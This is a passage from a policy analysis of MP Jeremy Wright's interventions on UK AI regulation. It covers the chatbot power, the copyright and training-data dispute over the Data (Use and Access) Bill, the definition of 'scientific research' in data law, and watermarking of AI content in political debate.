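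Ministers acknowledged this "uneven application" in March 2026. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services under the Act through regulations, which became the chatbot power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the power allows duties like those that search engines and social media companies already have on illegal content. In the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on the same day, the government again preferred a broad power to the detailed rules that the Lords had wanted (DLA Piper, 2026).

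Wright's complaint about the category rules is relevant here because Parliament has again given ministers a wide power and left them to settle the detail in regulations, which MPs can normally approve or reject but not amend. Regulations are quick to make, but ministers could use the power narrowly or not at all, and Parliament would have little say.

Wright did not discuss chatbots in his speeches of February 2025. He came closer in January 2026, with his question about X's AI tools.

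### What would carry over to an AI law

Wright did not apply these arguments to an AI law in the debates of February 2025, so applying them to one is an inference. His point about design seems to apply best to AI. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. A child could come to depend on a chatbot even if every reply was harmless, and a regulator that checked only individual replies would miss this.

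His objection to demanding proof may be stronger for AI than for social media. Nobody can show from experience that a safeguard prevents a disaster that has never happened, and by the time a regulator has good evidence about one model, companies may have replaced it. But a regulator with no evidence test could impose safeguards based on guesswork. One compromise would be to extend the safe harbour to companies that try a new safeguard and report the results, so that the code does not discourage experiments.

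The argument about small services is more evenly balanced. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, a company with an AI companion chatbot, over age checks for pornography. Novi had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), far below the category 1 threshold. An AI law that applied only to the largest companies would miss a service like this. But Ofcom was able to investigate Novi without putting it in category 1, which was Clark's point about small sites.

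The Act's system of risk assessment would be harder to copy. A social media company can see what happens on its own service, whereas an AI developer may know little about how other companies use its model in their products. An AI law would probably have to divide the duty to assess risk between the developer and those companies.

The sector-led approach has no general AI duty, so there is no single code or safe harbour to which Wright's criticisms could apply. His case for a Joint Committee fits this approach better, because several regulators share responsibility for AI. Three of them gave evidence on 4 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, an existing committee of MPs and peers (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that Ofcom regularly talked to the data protection regulator, with which it shares an office, but that some chatbots and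 image generators did not fall squarely within Ofcom's online safety remit.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012. She thought the government should first fund the existing regulators properly, including for joint work. The regulators also told Wright's committee that they had no power to approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The committee could draw attention to these problems, but only the government and Parliament could provide the money and powers.

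## His questions on training data, scientific research and AI-generated content

Wright asked his most specific questions about AI on two days in February 2025. On 12 February he asked ministers about the creative work that companies use to train AI models, and about the meaning of "scientific research" in a data bill. On 26 February he asked expert witnesses how AI would affect political debate and whether watermarks could help. He did not propose a rule on any of these subjects, though each question could lead to one.

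### Creative work as training data

Wright raised copyright in the Commons during an exchange about AI growth zones, the areas the government wants to use for AI infrastructure such as data centres. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025), he told the minister, Feryal Clark, that the growth of AI also depended on "a ready supply of data and other content". Much of it came from the creative industries, which had been part of his brief as Culture Secretary. He said they were "profoundly troubled" that companies were scraping their work (copying it in bulk with software) without permission or proper compensation.

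Wright pointed out that the Lords had amended the Data (Use and Access) Bill to address this. He asked whether the government would resolve the problem through that bill and, "if by other means, what other means and when?"

Clark replied that a consultation on copyright and AI would close on 25 February and that ministers would then review the responses. She did not choose between the bill and another measure or give a date, but she said that a speech on the bill that afternoon would go into more detail.

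Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, gave that speech, and he was inconsistent about whether the bill should deal with copyright. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the consultation was the right place to consider copyright and that legislation was "ultimately likely to be needed", which suggested a separate law. He later told a Labour MP that the bill was "the moment for this House to provide the certainty that both sides need". By May he was telling MPs that the bill had nothing to do with AI or copyright.

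Wright had named two complaints, about permission and pay. UK law already partly deals with the first. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to copy protected works in the UK to train a commercial model. Pay should follow from permission, since an owner who can refuse can also name a price. But a songwriter can't do either without knowing that a company has copied a song. And if the company trained its model abroad, it may not have broken UK law.

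### What the Lords amendments would have required

Baroness Kidron, the peer who had campaigned for broader child safety wording in the Online Safety Act, wrote the amendments to close both gaps. Her main clauses, as described by Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, would have worked as follows:

- Clause 135 applied UK copyright law to any general-purpose AI model linked to the UK, for example because a company marketed it there. It also covered web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites.
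- Clauses 136 and 137 required companies to be open about their crawlers and to disclose the works they had used, in enough detail for an owner to find their own.
- Clause 138 let the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, fine companies that broke the rules. Copyright owners could also take them to court.

Companies would also have had to use separate crawlers for search and for AI training. A newspaper could then have kept its articles out of training data without disappearing from search results.

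A trade body for large technology firms, the Computer and Communications Industry Association UK, had warned that transparency requirements could force companies to reveal trade secrets. Kidron replied that a model's commercial value lay in how its developer selected and weighted the data, and that each owner would learn only about their own work. Her reply is convincing when the owner is a single novelist, but less so when it is a large publisher or collecting society, which could learn a good deal about a model's training data by asking about millions of works.

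The other main objection was that the UK could not control what companies did abroad. Kyle told MPs not to imagine they had "extraterritorial reach that we simply do not have". But Kidron had taken her test of a link to the UK from the Online Safety Act, which already applies to foreign platforms with UK users. Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in the UK, though it cannot stop a company from withdrawing the product or undo copying that has already happened.

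### How the Commons removed them

The government used its Commons majority to take Kidron's clauses out. In their place, ministers offered to study the problem. On 7 May the Commons considered a new clause, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that gave them 12 months to assess the economic impact of the four options in their consultation:

- leave the law as it was
- require a licence in all cases
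- let AI companies mine data under a broad exception to copyright
- create the same exception but let owners opt out, with transparency measures

Ministers had said they preferred the opt-out. Many creators thought it would put the burden on them to protect work they already owned. UK AI, a trade body for the British AI sector, also opposed it, saying it would harm creators for "a minimal gain for a handful of global tech companies".

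The Lords kept sending back narrower versions of the transparency requirement. According to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Kyle asked MPs on 22 May to reject a version that required ministers to make transparency rules. He objected that it contained no enforcement powers and left too much to whoever held his job. That criticism was fair, but Kidron's original clauses did have enforcement powers, and the government had removed those too.

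Kyle admitted in the same speech that he had been wrong to think an opt-out could bring the two sides together. He also regretted that stating a preference had made him seem to take a side. He promised working groups and, later, a comprehensive law.

By 10 June the Lords were asking only for a statement and a draft bill. Sir Julian Smith, a Conservative MP, said the creative industries wanted "a timeline and a vehicle", which was close to what Wright had asked for in February. Chris Bryant, the minister, said Smith knew he would not provide one, according to Westminster Brief. Bryant did cut the deadline for the economic assessment and a wider report from 12 months to nine, and promised Parliament a progress statement within six months.

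Bryant also said that the government did not enforce copyright and that owners could sue. Copyright normally works this way, but that is little help to an owner who cannot find out what a company has used. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, reminded him that the last government had also set up a working group of AI companies and creative businesses. She said the AI companies had walked away from it, while Kyle said the Conservatives had cancelled it.

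Parliament passed the bill on 11 June after nine rounds between the two Houses, according to Foot Anstey's *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary "ping-pong"*. It became law on 19 June (UK Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2025). The Act requires ministers to report on copyright and AI but does not require AI companies to disclose anything. It left copyright law unchanged, as Bryant said, despite some press reports in June that it would allow AI companies to use copyright material.

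It is unclear whether Wright spoke in the Commons debates on the bill in May and June, because the Westminster Brief transcripts of 22 May and 10 June do not name most backbenchers. His known contributions on the bill are from 12 February and include his suggestion of a committee on digital regulation.

### Copyright policy since the Act

Ministers met both deadlines. They published the progress statement, UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 15 December. It described four technical working groups and more than 11,500 responses to the consultation. The full report followed on 18 March 2026, the last day of the nine-month period.

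In the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers formally dropped their preference for an opt-out. Most respondents had rejected it, and some AI developers also disliked it because they thought other countries would still have looser rules. Ministers did not choose another option. They said they would not reform copyright law until they were confident the changes would work, and proposed to work with industry to develop best practice on transparency.

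Ministers had some reason to be cautious, because they had little evidence that weaker copyright would bring AI investment to the UK, and American courts were still deciding whether training on protected works was lawful. But this uncertainty mainly concerned whether to create a copyright exception. Ministers agreed that greater transparency could help copyright owners assert their rights, so they had less reason to delay a duty to disclose.

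That summer the government had still not decided whether to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament, asked for a legal duty to do so and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied on 27 August that it was considering such proposals. In September the AI minister told a Commons committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" on AI regulation generally (Narayan, 2026).

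By October it was unclear which department was responsible for AI and copyright. The business and science department had answered the petition, but Dinenage wrote to a minister at the culture department to ask who was now in charge. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online.

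The courts may settle part of the question first. The photo agency Getty Images argues that Stability AI infringed its copyright in the UK with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Kidron cited the case as an example of creators trying to apply existing UK law to a model trained elsewhere. The High Court ruled against Getty in 2025, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

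Wright's February 2025 question remains only partly answered. The government did not use the Data Bill, and by October 2026 it had neither chosen another measure nor set a date for one.

### What counts as scientific research

Wright asked his other question about data on 12 February during Kyle's speech on the bill, when Kyle had been talking about transparency and public trust. Wright said the bill contained "some difficult concepts" and asked for a proper examination of two of them as it moved forward. He wanted to know precisely what was meant by "scientific research" and by "the public interest" that such research must serve. He did not mention AI or suggest a definition for either term.

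The definition matters because data protection law is more lenient towards research. A company that collects personal data for one purpose can normally reuse it only for a compatible one, and the law treats scientific research as compatible if the company follows certain safeguards.

Suppose a language-learning app has recorded thousands of customers practising their French, and its owner wants to use the recordings to train a speech model and sell it. For ordinary product development, the company has to show that the new use is compatible with the reason it collected the recordings, but it doesn't have to show this if it can call the work scientific research. It would still need a lawful basis and would have to protect the data, but customers would have less control over how their recordings were used.

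Clause 67 of the bill allowed commercial work to count as scientific research if it could reasonably be described as scientific. Viscount Colville had persuaded the Lords to add a public interest test, which might have excluded a company whose only aim was a better product.

Kyle told Wright that the government took the issue very seriously and would discuss it in "considerable depth in Committee". But later in the same speech he announced that the government would seek to overturn Colville's test, so it had already decided its position on one of Wright's two terms.

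Kyle argued that no one could expect scientists to define the outcomes of their work in advance. The research behind mRNA vaccines had no practical use for years, and today's AI grew out of work on neural networks that people had long thought unimportant. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, had called the test an undue bureaucratic burden.

His examples work well for basic research at a university. They fit the language app less well, because its owner knows exactly what the model is for. Parliament could have applied a public interest test only to commercial research, or asked whether a company would publish its findings, without making anyone predict a discovery.

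On 22 May Kyle said the Lords had reached agreement on scientific research. The Act has no general public interest test for such research, so companies will depend on how the data protection regulator and the courts interpret "scientific". Wright's question could have led to a tighter definition in the Act or to guidance from the regulator, but he asked only for MPs to examine the terms.

### AI and watermarking in political debate

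On 26 February, the day of his Westminster Hall debate on the Online Safety Act, Wright questioned witnesses at the Speaker's Conference. The Commons set up this committee in October 2024 to consider threats to MPs and candidates. He first asked whether anything could be done about the design of social media, which lets people stay anonymous and makes it easy to find "the 200 other people who believe the crazy thing you believe".

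He then said nobody had yet mentioned AI and asked how it would change things, "either positively or negatively". According to the Speaker's Conference's *Security of candidates, MPs and elections* (2025), Will Fletcher of the Jo Cox Foundation, a charity that campaigns against the abuse of politicians, said AI would make it much easier to produce convincing false information. Fletcher was particularly worried about pornographic deepfakes of women. He thought part of the solution was to teach people to question what they see online.

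Wright asked whether there was "more scope for watermarking, or something similar" to help them do that. A watermark here is a signal that an AI tool builds into its output to show where the output came from. Fletcher agreed, but said platforms needed to use watermarking consistently. He also assumed that people who set out to deceive would not use "purely voluntary" watermarking tools.

The main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that if only honest users label their images, people may trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have before. A legal duty on the companies that make AI tools would cover users of the big commercial products, but it would do less about someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer and switches the watermark off.

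Helen Margetts, a professor at Oxford, expected AI mainly to "turbocharge" existing online harms. She said that predictions of an "AI election" in 2024 had not come true in the UK, though the technology was still developing. Her team had found that messages tailored to individual voters were no more persuasive than the best single message from a GPT model. This does not show that AI messages fail to persuade. She said researchers were studying watermarks and warning labels, but these would not solve the problem alone. She thought AI would be needed to detect and remove harmful content. She also told the committee that much of the abuse came from people who had not used AI.

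A rule on watermarking could bind the makers of AI tools, the platforms that show their output, or both. Wright did not say which he had in mind, or whether watermarking should be compulsory. As of March 2026, the UK had no legal duty to label AI-generated content, according to the government's copyright report. Most people who answered the consultation liked the principle of labelling, but many wanted a lighter approach to work a person had made with some help from AI. Ministers planned a taskforce on labelling, with an interim report due in autumn 2026. In her October letter, Dinenage asked what progress ministers had made in setting it up.
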